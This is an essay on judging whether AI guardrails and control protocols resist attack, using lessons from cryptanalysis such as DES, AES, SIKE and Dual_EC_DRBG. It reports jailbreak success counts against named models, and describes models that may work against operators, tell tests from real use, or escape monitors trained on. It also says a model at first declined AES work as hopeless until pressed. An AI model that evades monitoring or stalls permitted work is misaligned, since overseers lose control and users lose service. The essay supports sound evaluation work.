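# How to establish that an AI monitoring scheme resists attack: lessons from cryptography

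## What it means to say that a monitoring scheme resists attack

Companies that offer large AI models to the public use monitoring schemes, which watch an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and block or report the ones that look harmful. Anyone deciding whether to rely on such a scheme usually has to go mainly on a test in which people attacked it for some time and did not get through. How much confidence that result justifies is still an open question for AI. Cryptographers, who study methods for keeping messages secret, have dealt with the same question for well over a century, because they also have to decide whether to trust a cipher that nobody has broken yet.

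### Guardrails and control protocols

The monitor is the part of the scheme that does the watching. It may be a small program, a second AI model or a person. A scheme that guards against misuse by users is called a guardrail. If someone asks a chatbot which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, a classifier (a program trained on examples of harmful and harmless text) scores the request before the model answers. The score is low, because a careful parent might well ask this, and the model replies. If another user asks for help with gassing a neighbour, the score passes a threshold and the user gets a refusal. Often another classifier scores the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway, which catches some harmful requests that looked innocent. Wherever the operator sets the threshold, the guardrail will allow some harmful requests and block some harmless ones.

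The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026), a survey of the field that drew on more than 100 experts, says such filters are very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, but that some attacks still get past them. A jailbreak is a way of using a model that gets past its guardrails. A universal jailbreak works across a class of harmful requests, so an attacker needs to find it only once.

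A control protocol is meant to address a different risk, that the AI system itself may work against the people who run it. Companies let models write code and run commands for long stretches with little supervision, and a control protocol has to keep that safe even if the model is trying to do harm. Generally, another model or a person checks what the system does and can delay a suspicious action, while the operator limits what the system can access. The monitor may look at the system's actions, its internal computations or its chain of thought, which is the intermediate text a model produces before its answer.

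The outside user and the monitored model are very different attackers. An outside user has to look for weaknesses by sending messages, and risks losing the account by doing so. The model is present for every task, may know a good deal about the monitor, and can behave perfectly for months before it attacks once. Some models can also tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to the press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (PR Newswire, 2026). Monitoring can also fail without any malice. Bengio and colleagues point to research in which monitoring became unreliable after developers trained a system on the monitor's scores. This is to be expected, because such training rewards behaviour that escapes the monitor as well as behaviour that is harmless.

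Accuracy, the share of a large sample of typical inputs that a classifier sorts correctly, is a poor measure of resistance to attack, because attackers do not send typical inputs. Developers often describe classifiers this way, and for a program that sorts holiday photographs the figure is sensible. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing machine-learning defences, gives the arithmetic for a system that fails on one input in a billion. If a tester tries a million random inputs, the chance of seeing even one failure is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000, or just under 0.1%, so the tester can hardly tell this system from one that never fails. An attacker who searches for the failure may find it quickly, and can then use it every time.

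If the monitored model did nothing wrong while the developers were collecting their sample, the sample contains no misconduct, and the accuracy figure measures only how rarely the monitor raises a false alarm. To learn anything about the misconduct a monitor misses, evaluators have to supply examples of misconduct themselves.

### Threat models and the enemy who knows the system

A claim that a monitoring scheme resists attack has a definite meaning only when it comes with a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they know, what they can do and what counts as their success. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defence, arguing that a claim of robustness without one is usually either impossible to refute or trivially false. Such a claim is trivially false if the attacker has no limits, because they could then tamper directly with the model.

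A refutable claim about a guardrail might be that a member of the public with a paid account, a full description of the classifiers and two weeks to try will not get useful answers to most of a fixed list of prohibited questions. A claim about a control protocol would have to be quite different, because the attacker is the model, success may consist of a single harmful action that nobody notices in time, and the model's work determines how many chances it gets. Good evidence for the guardrail claim would therefore be poor evidence for the control claim, even if both schemes used the same classifier.

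Another reason to include resource limits in the claim is that, without them, an attacker could probably jailbreak nearly every model on the market. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers have consistently found new ways through the safeguards of the most advanced models. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) therefore adds practical limits, such as computing effort, to the description of what an attacker can do. Carlini and colleagues don't count an attack that exceeds the stated limits as a break, but they think it is well worth publishing because it may show that the defence is of limited use in practice.

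Cryptography's firmest rule about the threat model concerns what the attacker knows. It comes from *La cryptographie militaire*, an article of January 1883 in which the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a cipher that a whole army could use. The second is that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without harm. This requirement applies to the material part of the system, such as tables, code dictionaries or machines, and not to the key, the short piece of information that the correspondents agree on and can change.

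His reason was practical. An army has to give its cipher system to many people and may lose a copy in any engagement, so the system can leak even if no clerk commits treason. He wanted the war ministry to accept only a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could freely copy. He also had reason to doubt the ministry's ability to judge ciphers. During the Russo-Turkish war, a coded dispatch arrived on a Sunday, when the official in charge of the cipher was away. The minister asked a staff officer to try it without the key, and the officer read it within a few hours.

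*Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) states the modern form of the rule, that security must lie only in the choice of keys and the designer should regard everything else as public knowledge. More generally, every secret is a point where a system can fail, so a designer should rely on few secrets and be able to replace them easily. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, the 1949 paper that gave the subject a mathematical basis, Shannon assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used". He granted that real codebreakers often do not know it, but kept the assumption as "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because a designer must expect the enemy to find out eventually.

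For a monitoring scheme, the principle calls for an adaptive test, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack against it. A scheme that withstands a fully informed attacker will also withstand an ignorant one, but the reverse is not true. Assuming that the attacker knows the defence is hardly pessimistic for control protocols, since descriptions of the protocol may appear in the model's training data or in the company code it works on.

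It is less clear what corresponds to the key. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender some secrets, provided that the defender can replace them easily and an attacker cannot extract them by querying the system. A classifier's internal settings meet neither condition well, because the company has to retrain the classifier to change them and each refusal reveals a little about where the threshold lies. However, Kerckhoffs's principle concerns what a designer should assume. It does not by itself require anyone to publish a design, and companies and researchers disagree about whether to do so.

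### Schneier's law

The first person to attack a scheme is usually its designer. In the security newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, Schneier (1998) warned amateur cipher designers that anybody, from a beginner to the best cryptographer alive, can make an algorithm "that he himself can't break". It is hard, he wrote, to make one that nobody else can break after years of analysis. The writer Cory Doctorow named this observation Schneier's law in 2004, but the idea is older. As Schneier acknowledges in *Schneier's Law*, Charles Babbage remarked in 1864 that everyone moderately acquainted with deciphering feels sure they can construct a cipher that no one else can read. Schneier's point is narrower than Babbage's, since he objects specifically to people offering their failure to break their own cipher as evidence that it is unbreakable.

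A designer's failure to break their own scheme is weak evidence that it resists attack. A designer who had thought of an attack would have designed against it, so any remaining weaknesses are likely to be of a kind that the designer does not see. *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, an essay on Schneier's website, describes a client who insisted on inventing a cipher despite having no experience of analysing them. Schneier's firm broke it in a day, and when the client repaired it, the firm broke the new version in two days. The more serious problem, according to the essay, is designs that survive a first short review, because usually nobody examines them again and people go on trusting them on very little evidence.

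Despite the law, a designer's word has some value if the designer has a record of breaking other people's designs. Schneier's team spent more than 1,000 hours attacking its own cipher, Twofish, and he gave the result some weight only because everybody on the team had such a record. He would therefore ask anyone who vouches for a system what they have broken.

Writers on AI safety adopted this attitude early. They urged researchers to assume that every safety proposal, starting with their own, was broken until it had survived a sustained attack, and they judged expertise by the flaws a person had found in proposals. They explained well how designers go wrong, which is by picturing an adversary who looks at the scheme, finds it baffling and gives up. They also noted that an AI system becomes an enemy only if something has gone wrong in making it, whereas a cipher always has one. This difference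 hardly matters for a control protocol, which has to be designed on the assumption that something has gone wrong.

### What a clean test is worth

A short piece of probability connects these ideas. Let p be the probability, before the test, that a break exists within the stated threat model. Let d be the detection power of the test, the chance that it would have found a break if one existed. A test can come out clean in two ways. Either there is a break and the testers missed it, which has probability p(1 − d), or there is no break, which has probability 1 − p and leaves nothing to find. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a break exists after a clean test is the share of the missed breaks in that total:

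p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

If p = 0.5, an even chance, and d = 0.9, the formula gives 0.05/0.55, so a clean test leaves a 9% probability of a break. If d = 0.3, it gives 0.35/0.85, or 41%. Both developers can truthfully report that testers found nothing, but the first has learned much more. The million random inputs described above have even less detection power for a one-in-a-billion failure, about 0.001, so a clean result leaves the probability at almost 50%.

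The starting value matters too. Carlini and colleagues observed that other researchers quickly show that most papers proposing defences are wrong, so p = 0.9 may be fairer than p = 0.5 for an untried defence. Even if a test with d = 0.9 then finds no flaw, the chance that there is one is still 47%. The calculation also starts again after a repair, because the repaired scheme is a new scheme, as Schneier's client found out.

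Nobody knows p or d, so the outputs deserve no more confidence than the guesses that went in. But a developer who concludes from a clean test that a guardrail is safe has already assumed a high d, and it is better to state that assumption so that others can dispute it. People who search for lost ships and aircraft have used partly subjective estimates in this way for decades, and one of their searches shows how an estimate of d can go wrong.

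Air France Flight 447 disappeared over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team mapped the probable position of the wreck after two years of failed searches. They lowered the weight of each possible position according to the chance that the earlier searches would have found the wreck there, applying the formula above to many places. In one of those searches, ships had listened for the acoustic beacons on the two flight recorders. The team put the chance that a beacon had survived the crash at 0.8 and the chance of hearing a working beacon within range at 0.9. They deliberately capped the second figure at 0.9 because estimates from manufacturers and operators tend to be optimistic. The detection power was 0.92 if the beacons survived or failed independently, but only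 0.72 if they survived or failed together. The team used a weighted average of 0.77.

The wreck was in an area that the listening ships had covered thoroughly. When investigators connected a recovered beacon to a fully charged battery, it gave no signal. Both beacons had probably failed, so the ships would have had almost no chance of hearing them. The team had doubted the beacons enough to draw a second map that left them out, and the wreck lies in a high-probability region of that map.

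If two independent tests of a monitor each have d = 0.3 and find nothing, an even chance of a break falls to 33%. But two teams that share a toolkit and a blind spot are more like the two beacons, and the second team may add almost nothing. Stone and colleagues also made an allowance that AI evaluators could copy. Aircraft and ships had searched the surface for nearly six days without finding debris, and they gave a probability of 0.7 to the possibility that this search had been ineffective for unknown reasons. This caps d at 0.3, however long the search lasts. An evaluator who is only 30% confident that the testers were looking in the right way should likewise not let an even chance of a break fall below 41%.

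One way to check that a search works is to see what else it finds. The sonar crews who later scanned the seabed picked up objects as small as oil drums, which showed that their equipment was working. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, had a comparable check when they tested four leading models for the research organisation FAR.AI in July 2026. They tried 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 guided by experts, and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five dangerous fields. On xAI's Grok 4.5, they found 63 universal jailbreaks by random search and 385 with expert guidance. On Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, they found 18 and 231. The toolkit could evidently find breaks, and it found far more when experts guided it.

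The same toolkit produced no universal jailbreak against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That is evidence in favour of those two models, but Timm and colleagues say it does not guarantee security. They left out methods that adjust an attack to the target's responses, which a determined attacker could use. The high counts on Grok and Gemini therefore establish a good d for common attacks on weakly defended models, but d is lower, and unknown, for an attacker who studies a well-defended model and keeps trying.

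If the remaining probability seems too high, evaluators can try to raise d by using attackers who know more, have more time or stand to gain more from success, and by checking more carefully whether those attackers would have found a break. The alternative is evidence that does not depend on a failed search. Cryptographers have some from security reductions, which are proofs that anyone who breaks a scheme could also solve a problem that mathematicians believe to be hard.

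## Public competitions and years of attempted breaks in cryptography

Even with a security reduction, somebody still has to judge whether the underlying mathematical problem is hard. The most widely used ciphers have no reduction, and nobody has proved outright that any cipher with a short, reusable key is secure. Cryptographers trust the widely used ciphers because capable people have attacked them in public for years and have published how far they got. How strongly that record supports a cipher's security depends on who attempted the attacks and what they knew.

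### DES and its secret design reasons

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to encrypt the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. Without encryption, a thief could tap the line, copy the message that authorises a payout and send it repeatedly. Coppersmith (1994), a member of the IBM team, recounts this in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. The US government adopted the team's cipher in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES) and published the whole algorithm, but IBM kept its reasons for the design secret.

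DES splits a 64-bit block of text into two halves and mixes them with the key in 16 rounds. Nearly everything in a round is simple shuffling and adding of bits, which an attacker could undo by solving linear equations. The exception is eight small tables, called S-boxes, that each turn six bits into four. The tables were public, but IBM did not explain how it had chosen the numbers in them. People also knew that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had advised IBM. According to an encyclopedia article in the digital library SolarSPELL, the agency tried to get the key shortened from 64 bits to 48, and the two sides settled on 56. Many people suspected that the tables hid a trap door.

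They had to wait for good evidence until 1990, when two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, introduced a general method of breaking ciphers called differential cryptanalysis. An attacker who tries to follow one message through DES soon loses track of it, because unknown key bits enter at every S-box. In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker has two messages encrypted that differ in a known way, and follows only the difference. DES adds the same key bits to both messages, so the key cancels out of the difference. The S-boxes change the difference, but they produce some output differences more often than others. In one case that Coppersmith gives, 8 of the 32 possible pairs of inputs lead to the same output difference, where an even spread would give two. The attacker links such likely steps through all the rounds, has an enormous number of pairs encrypted, and looks for pairs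 that come out as predicted, because those pairs reveal parts of the key.

Biham and Shamir, in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer, and could break versions with up to 15 rounds faster than by trying every key. They later broke all 16 rounds, but that attack requires the machine holding the secret key to encrypt about 2^47 (140 trillion) messages chosen by the attacker, which Coppersmith reasonably calls infeasible. DES would have been much weaker if IBM had filled its substitution tables at random.

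Coppersmith then revealed that IBM had known the method since 1974 and had designed the tables to resist it. One design rule allowed no more than 8 of the 32 pairs to share an output difference, so a prediction for one S-box is correct at most a quarter of the time. If the steps are roughly independent, a pattern that passes through 20 S-boxes has a probability of at most (1/4)^20, about one in a trillion. Other rules forced every pattern through many S-boxes. After talks with the NSA, IBM kept the rules secret because they would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers.

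So the secrecy had hidden a strength. It was still reasonable to suspect a trap door, since outsiders could not tell whether the unexplained tables hid a strength or a weakness. The episode also weakens the case for relying on the passage of time. By 1990 DES had gone 13 years without a published break, but for nearly all of that time public researchers had lacked the most important tool. DES held because its designers had already used that tool on it. However, they had not anticipated every attack. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi published another general method, linear cryptanalysis, which needs about 2^43 messages and which the tables resist less well.

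The simplest attack, trying one key after another, eventually broke DES. Critics had complained since the 1970s that its 56-bit key was too short, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for $250,000 that found a key this way in 56 hours.

### The AES competition

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, looked for a successor very differently, as *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001) describes. NIST announced the project in January 1997, discussed the criteria at a public workshop in April and issued a formal call for entries in September. Entries had to be unclassified, open to public inspection and royalty-free worldwide, and they had to encrypt 128-bit blocks with keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. Security counted most, ahead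 of cost and features such as simplicity.

In August 1998 NIST presented 15 candidate ciphers, from teams in 12 countries, at the first of three open conferences. Many of the entrants were expert codebreakers, and every rival they eliminated improved their own chances. Six cryptographers, including designers of two rival ciphers, wrote up an attack on Deutsche Telekom's entry, MAGENTA, during the conference. Lars Knudsen and Vincent Rijmen, who were on competing teams, found weaknesses in the Australian entry, LOKI97. This kind of competition addresses Schneier's law well, because a dozen rival designers had the skill and a strong motive to find what a cipher's own designer had missed.

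After a second conference in March 1999, NIST chose five finalists and asked the public to attack them. The last column of the table gives NIST's view of each cipher's safety margin against known attacks.

| Finalist | Designers | Rounds | Security margin, according to NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARS | IBM | 32, of which 16 use the key | High |
| RC6 | RSA Laboratories | 20 | Adequate |
| Rijndael | Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen | 10, 12 or 14, depending on the key | Adequate |
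| Serpent | Ross Anderson, Eli Biham and Lars Knudsen | 32 | High |
| Twofish | Bruce Schneier and five colleagues | 16 | High |

Researchers submitted 37 papers for the third conference, in April 2000. NIST also received 136 sets of comments, and it posted all the papers and comments on its website. NIST considered giving each cipher a numerical score but decided against it because people could not agree on how to weight the criteria, and the scores would have looked more objective than they were. In October 2000 it picked Rijndael, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) the following year. Rijndael had a sufficient security margin, though not the largest, and it ran fast in little memory on almost any device.

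NIST also had to decide whether to choose more than one winner. Some commenters wanted a second algorithm or an official backup in case somebody broke the first. Nechvatal and colleagues report that most people at the conference preferred a single standard, which is cheaper to build and makes it easier for products to work together. NIST agreed, and pointed out that older approved ciphers would stay in use and that it could return to the other finalists if someone broke the winner.

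NIST used the same format again for hash functions, which turn a file of any length into a short fingerprint. A hash function fails if somebody can find two files with the same fingerprint. In 2004 and 2005, a team led by the Chinese mathematician Xiaoyun Wang did this for one common function and showed how to do it for another. NIST opened the SHA-3 competition in 2007, received 64 entries and chose Keccak in 2012. Nobody had broken the existing standard, SHA-2, but Keccak was appealing partly because it works quite differently, so a single discovery is unlikely to break both.

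### Reduced rounds and the margin that remains

Nobody has come close to breaking AES in practice, so the most informative attacks are on weakened versions of it. AES with a 128-bit key has ten rounds. Cryptanalysts attack reduced versions with fewer rounds, then try to extend the attacks to more. The rounds that no known attack reaches are the security margin. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gives two reasons for studying reduced versions. A technique that works on a reduced version may later extend to the full cipher, and the reduced version helps researchers estimate the full cipher's security level. The security level is the amount of work the best known attack needs, measured in bits, and n bits means about 2^n operations.

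Researchers had reached seven of the ten rounds by 2000, and 26 years later they are still at seven. The best known attack on all ten, which Andrey Bogdanov, Dmitry Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger published in 2011, takes about 2^126 operations. That is about a quarter of the work of trying every key, and no computer could do either. A 2009 attack on the version with a 256-bit key takes about 2^100 operations, but it works only if the victim encrypts messages under several keys that differ in ways the attacker has chosen. A properly built system never does this, so whether the attack counts as a break depends on the threat model.

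In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had made the best attack on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster. The earlier attack had to guess one of 256 values at one stage and look up each guess in a huge table. The model found a fingerprint that is the same for every value, so one lookup replaces 256. The attacker still needs 2^105 chosen messages, about 4 followed by 31 zeros, and the attack still does not extend to the remaining three rounds.

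The number of rounds broken doesn't show how practical an attack is, however. LEA, a cipher for small devices, has 24 rounds. The best published attack on 13 of them needed 2^98 pairs of messages, far too many to be practical. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview can break the same 13 rounds with fewer than 2^30 messages in under an hour on a desktop computer, which makes the attack practical even though it reaches no more rounds than before. A thin margin can also disappear quickly. Biham and Shamir broke 15 of DES's 16 rounds, and an attack on all 16 followed less than two years later.

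Reduced-round attacks test whether cryptanalysts' methods work on a cipher. Cryptanalysts who can break seven rounds of AES have shown that their methods work on it, and they can measure how much harder each further round makes the attack. This makes their search more likely to find a break in the full cipher if one exists, but doesn't guarantee it, because a new idea might break all ten rounds at once.

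Developers of guardrails could try something similar. They could switch off one classifier at a time, tell the attackers more, or allow them more attempts, and record when attacks begin to succeed and what resources they require. The results would be less reliable than for ciphers. The rounds of a cipher are nearly identical, so cryptanalysts can extrapolate from seven rounds to ten with some confidence, but nobody has shown that layers of classifiers behave so regularly. Machine-learning defences are also much weaker to begin with. In *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, a 2022 talk, Carlini said that AES was "basically perfect" within six years, while undergraduates were still breaking newly published machine-learning defences.

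### Rainbow and SIKE

AES encrypts with a key that both sides already share. People use public-key cryptography to agree on that key over the internet or to sign a document, and most of it depends on problems that a large quantum computer could solve. NIST therefore began a third competition, for "post-quantum" schemes that would resist such a computer. According to *Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a page from NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, the process began in 2016 and led to three standards in August 2024. NIST's *Workshops and Timeline* (2017), which the agency keeps up to date, lists six conferences between 2018 and 2025. The competition was at least as open as the one for AES, but two of its most advanced candidates were broken within six months of each other in 2022.

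Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005, was one of seven finalists. In February 2022 Ward Beullens, then at IBM Research in Zurich, showed that a laptop could recover the secret key of its smallest proposed version in 53 hours on average.

A Rainbow public key is a set of quadratic equations in many unknowns that are hard to solve without knowing a hidden family of solutions, which is the secret key. Beullens picked a random point and computed how the equations change around it, which gives linear equations that are much easier to solve. About once in 15 tries, those linear equations have a solution that belongs to the hidden family. Adding them to the original equations then removes enough unknowns for standard software to find that solution, and the rest of the key can be computed from it. The attack uses no exotic mathematics, and specialists could have found it at any time in the previous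 16 years.

SIKE, a scheme for agreeing on keys, was based on a 2011 proposal. On 5 July 2022 NIST advanced it to a fourth round of review. On 30 July Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven posted an attack that recovered the key of the smallest version in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor. Breaking the largest version took less than a day.

The secret in SIKE is a route from one elliptic curve to another through a vast network of such curves. Finding the route from its two ends alone still looks very hard. But the key exchange also requires each side to publish where its secret route sends certain points of the starting curve. Castryck and Decru combined those published points with a 1997 theorem by Ernst Kani about gluing two elliptic curves into a surface. They guess a short piece of the route, build the surface that matches the guess and follow it through a series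 of steps. The surface splits into two curves at the end if the guess is right, and almost certainly does not otherwise. They repeat this check to recover the route piece by piece.

Everyone in the field knew about the extra points, and in 2017 Christophe Petit had shown that they helped an attacker against some unusual variants of the scheme. Kani's theorem had been in print for 25 years, but few of the people trying to break SIKE had read it, and those who knew it were mostly geometers with no interest in SIKE. David Jao, one of the scheme's inventors, said afterwards that cryptographers, himself included, often did not know as much mathematics as they should.

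Suppose a scheme has an even chance of containing a break, and reviewers have a 20% chance of finding it in each year of review. After ten clean years, the chance that a break exists falls to about 10%. Now suppose that, if a break exists, there is a 50% chance that it depends on an idea none of the reviewers has. After the same ten years, the chance that a break exists is still 36%, and further years with the same reviewers can't bring it below a third. These figures are invented, but SIKE seems to have been in roughly this position. A better measure than years would be the number of hours that people with relevant and varied knowledge spent seriously trying to break the scheme, but nobody records this.

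The competition did expose both flaws before NIST standardised either scheme. Google and Cloudflare had tried SIKE on real web traffic in 2019, but they combined it with a conventional scheme so that an eavesdropper would have had to break both. In SIKE's case, the timing was partly luck. NIST had just given SIKE another round of review because it was still a candidate for a standard, and nothing in the rules guaranteed that Castryck and Decru would finish their attack before NIST standardised it.

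### Dual_EC_DRBG

Public scrutiny can also find a flaw without leading to any change. Encryption needs random numbers for its keys, and anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In June 2006 NIST published a standard with four random number generators, one of which, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. It was far slower than the other three, and researchers had already noticed that its output was not quite random.

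The generator uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and keeps a secret number, s. Points on such a curve can be added together, and s times Q means Q added to itself s times. The generator computes s times Q and outputs most of the digits of the result. It computes s times P to get its next secret number. The standard listed P and Q but gave no origin for Q.

At a cryptography conference in August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained why this mattered. Whoever chose the points could have picked a number d and arranged that P equals d times Q. After seeing some output, that person could try the 65,536 possibilities for the missing digits and obtain s times Q. Multiplying by d gives s times P, which is the generator's next secret number and makes every later output predictable. Other people cannot work out d from P and Q, so they cannot use this trap door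 or prove that anyone knows d. Shumow and Ferguson suggested choosing a fresh, random Q, and they did not accuse anyone.

NIST left the generator in the standard for another six years, and the security company RSA kept it as the default in a popular software library. In September 2013 newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, indicated that the agency had planted a weakness in the standard. NIST then advised people to stop using the generator and withdrew it in 2014. By then an intruder had already tampered with the generator in firewalls made by Juniper Networks. The company found unauthorised code in its products in 2015, and researchers worked out that the intruder had replaced Juniper's version of Q with another one.

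Public review of Dual_EC_DRBG produced a correct warning in 14 months. The process broke down afterwards because no one had to answer the warning or show how Q had been chosen, and NIST relied heavily on the NSA's expertise. DES had also contained unexplained numbers and involved the NSA, but there the innocent explanation turned out to be true. Since a standards body cannot tell the two cases apart by trusting the designer, it can insist on constants with a public explanation. Similarly, a credible report of a flaw in a company's monitor improves security only if somebody has the duty to act on it.

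### AI cryptanalysts and the lattice results of 2026

Most of the schemes that survived the post-quantum competition depend on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. It is hard, for example, to find the shortest step from one grid point to another given only a poor description of the grid. In 2022 NIST called for additional signature schemes. One entry, a lattice scheme called HAWK, passed two rounds of expert review over two years. Mythos Preview then found a much better attack on it in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000.

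The attack on HAWK, like the one on SIKE, drew on earlier research. Researchers had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice would make an attack possible, but they had not settled whether anyone could find such a symmetry. The model found one. According to Anthropic, two copies of the model worked on the idea, and one dismissed it too early as infeasible while the other kept going. The researcher in charge was not an expert on lattices and mostly helped with project management. According to The Hacker News (2026), the estimated work to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38 for a small version of HAWK, from 2^150 to 2^108 for the middle size and from 2^288 to 2^182 for the largest. Recovering a key is still infeasible for the two larger versions, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its security, and short keys were much of its attraction. The newsletter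 qtonicquantum notes that the designers withdrew HAWK 17 hours after the attack became public, although they had known about the attack since June.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published more lattice results from one of its models, and these concern the standards themselves. Two weeks earlier, the company had shown them to members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the main result is a quantum-computer attack on structured lattices, which have a repeating algebraic pattern that makes keys shorter and encryption faster. NIST's standards ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures, use structured lattices. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein had already argued on The cr.yp.to blog (2026) that no expert would now recommend relying on ideal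 lattices, the simplest structured kind.

The panel's verdict depends on distinguishing how many operations an attack needs from how fast that number grows with the size of the lattice, n. Cryptographers had believed that for attacks on structured lattices the number grows exponentially. For the new attack it grows much more slowly, roughly as n^(c log n), where c is a constant for a given type of scheme. The standards use n = 256, so log n, to base 2, is 8 and the formula gives 2^(64c). If c were 1, the attack would need about 2^64 operations and would be a disaster. If c were 16, it would need 2^1024, far more than it takes to try every key of AES. This is a simplification, but it shows why the formula alone isn't enough to tell whether the attack is practical. CIRG estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards. The older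 attacks need far fewer operations than that and are already impractical.

CIRG therefore concluded that the attack does not endanger the standards at present, and it advised everyone to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography. It expects other researchers to improve the attack soon but does not know whether the improvements will make real systems easier to break. In the meantime, it recommends using the highest security level an application can support, combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, and building systems that can switch quickly between schemes. It also wants NIST to standardise a more diverse set of schemes, even if some are less efficient. NIST weighed similar arguments in 2000 and chose a single algorithm for AES. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards, urged organisations to adopt them faster, and called for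 existing projections to be re-examined now that AI provides such capable tools for analysis.

A more serious warning concerns cryptography already in use. On 2 December, US agencies said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current systems, but that these did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the mathematics and have always been there. The companies are withholding their methods. They say the post-quantum standards are unaffected, and they plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

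If a cipher has withstood human experts for 20 years, that is good evidence that it resists human experts using the methods of those years, but weaker evidence that it resists an attacker who can do several years of that work in a week and knows the research in geometry as well as cryptography. A scheme's age is therefore weaker evidence of its security than it used to be, especially if few people ever examined the scheme. Anthropic expects models to find previously unnoticed weaknesses in many of these little-studied ciphers.

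The same tools can also produce favourable evidence faster. Mythos Preview generated about a billion tokens, or fragments of text, in its work on AES and did not get past seven rounds. That is stronger evidence of the full cipher's security than another year without a published attack would be. CIRG reasoned similarly about unstructured lattices, which lack the repeating pattern. Anthropic's research had found a new attack on structured lattices but no better attack on the mainstream schemes that use unstructured ones, and the panel counted this as meaningful evidence of those schemes' security.

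A scheme's reputation for strength can reduce the scrutiny that the reputation is supposed to reflect. Mythos Preview at first would not work on AES because it judged further progress impossible on a cipher that so many people had studied. It began a serious search only after a researcher had pressed it several times. Human researchers presumably make the same judgment without writing it down. Attacks can also be hard to check. The model took about a week to find its AES attack, and two people needed nearly a month to confirm that it was correct. The HAWK attack was much easier to check, because anyone can run it and see whether it recovers the key.

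Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, welcomes attacks by AI. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that confidence should come from a system's ability to withstand scrutiny and adapt to discoveries, not just from an absence of attacks. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her view is common in the field. It assumes that researchers hear about failed searches for attacks as well as successful ones, and at present they mostly hear about the successes. CIRG has asked AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. With that information, a cryptographer could estimate the chance that a failed search would have found an attack if one existed, which a scheme's age has never made possible. Someone judging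 a guardrail after a test that found no breaks needs the same three facts from the people who attacked it.

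## Proofs by reduction in cryptography

AES encrypts 128 bits at a time, just enough for "see you tomorrow". To encrypt anything longer, software must use the cipher within a larger scheme, which can be weak even if the cipher is strong. For example, if a program encrypts each block separately under the same key, equal blocks of text give equal blocks of ciphertext, and an eavesdropper can see when a message repeats. Few such schemes will ever face decades of public attack, as AES has. A security reduction to AES shows that breaking the scheme would require breaking AES, so AES's record also counts as evidence for the scheme.

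*Computer-Aided Cryptographic Proofs* (Barthe, Grégoire and Zanella-Béguelin, 2012) gives the usual form of a proof by reduction. For any attacker A against the scheme, there is an attacker B against the assumption, and if A is likely to succeed in a certain time, B is likely to succeed in a related time. The proof consists mainly of showing how to build B and how much slower or less successful B is than A.

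### Security games and the attacker's advantage

Proving a scheme secure requires a definition of "secure", and the obvious definitions are too weak. One definition requires only that an attacker cannot work out the key, but a scheme that ignores its key and sends the message unencrypted would meet it. Another requires only that an attacker cannot recover the whole message, which would allow a scheme that encrypts just the second half. Goldreich (2006) gives both examples in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, a defence of the theoretical approach, and says they relate to real cases, in which people proved that a scheme met a poor definition and attackers later broke the scheme.

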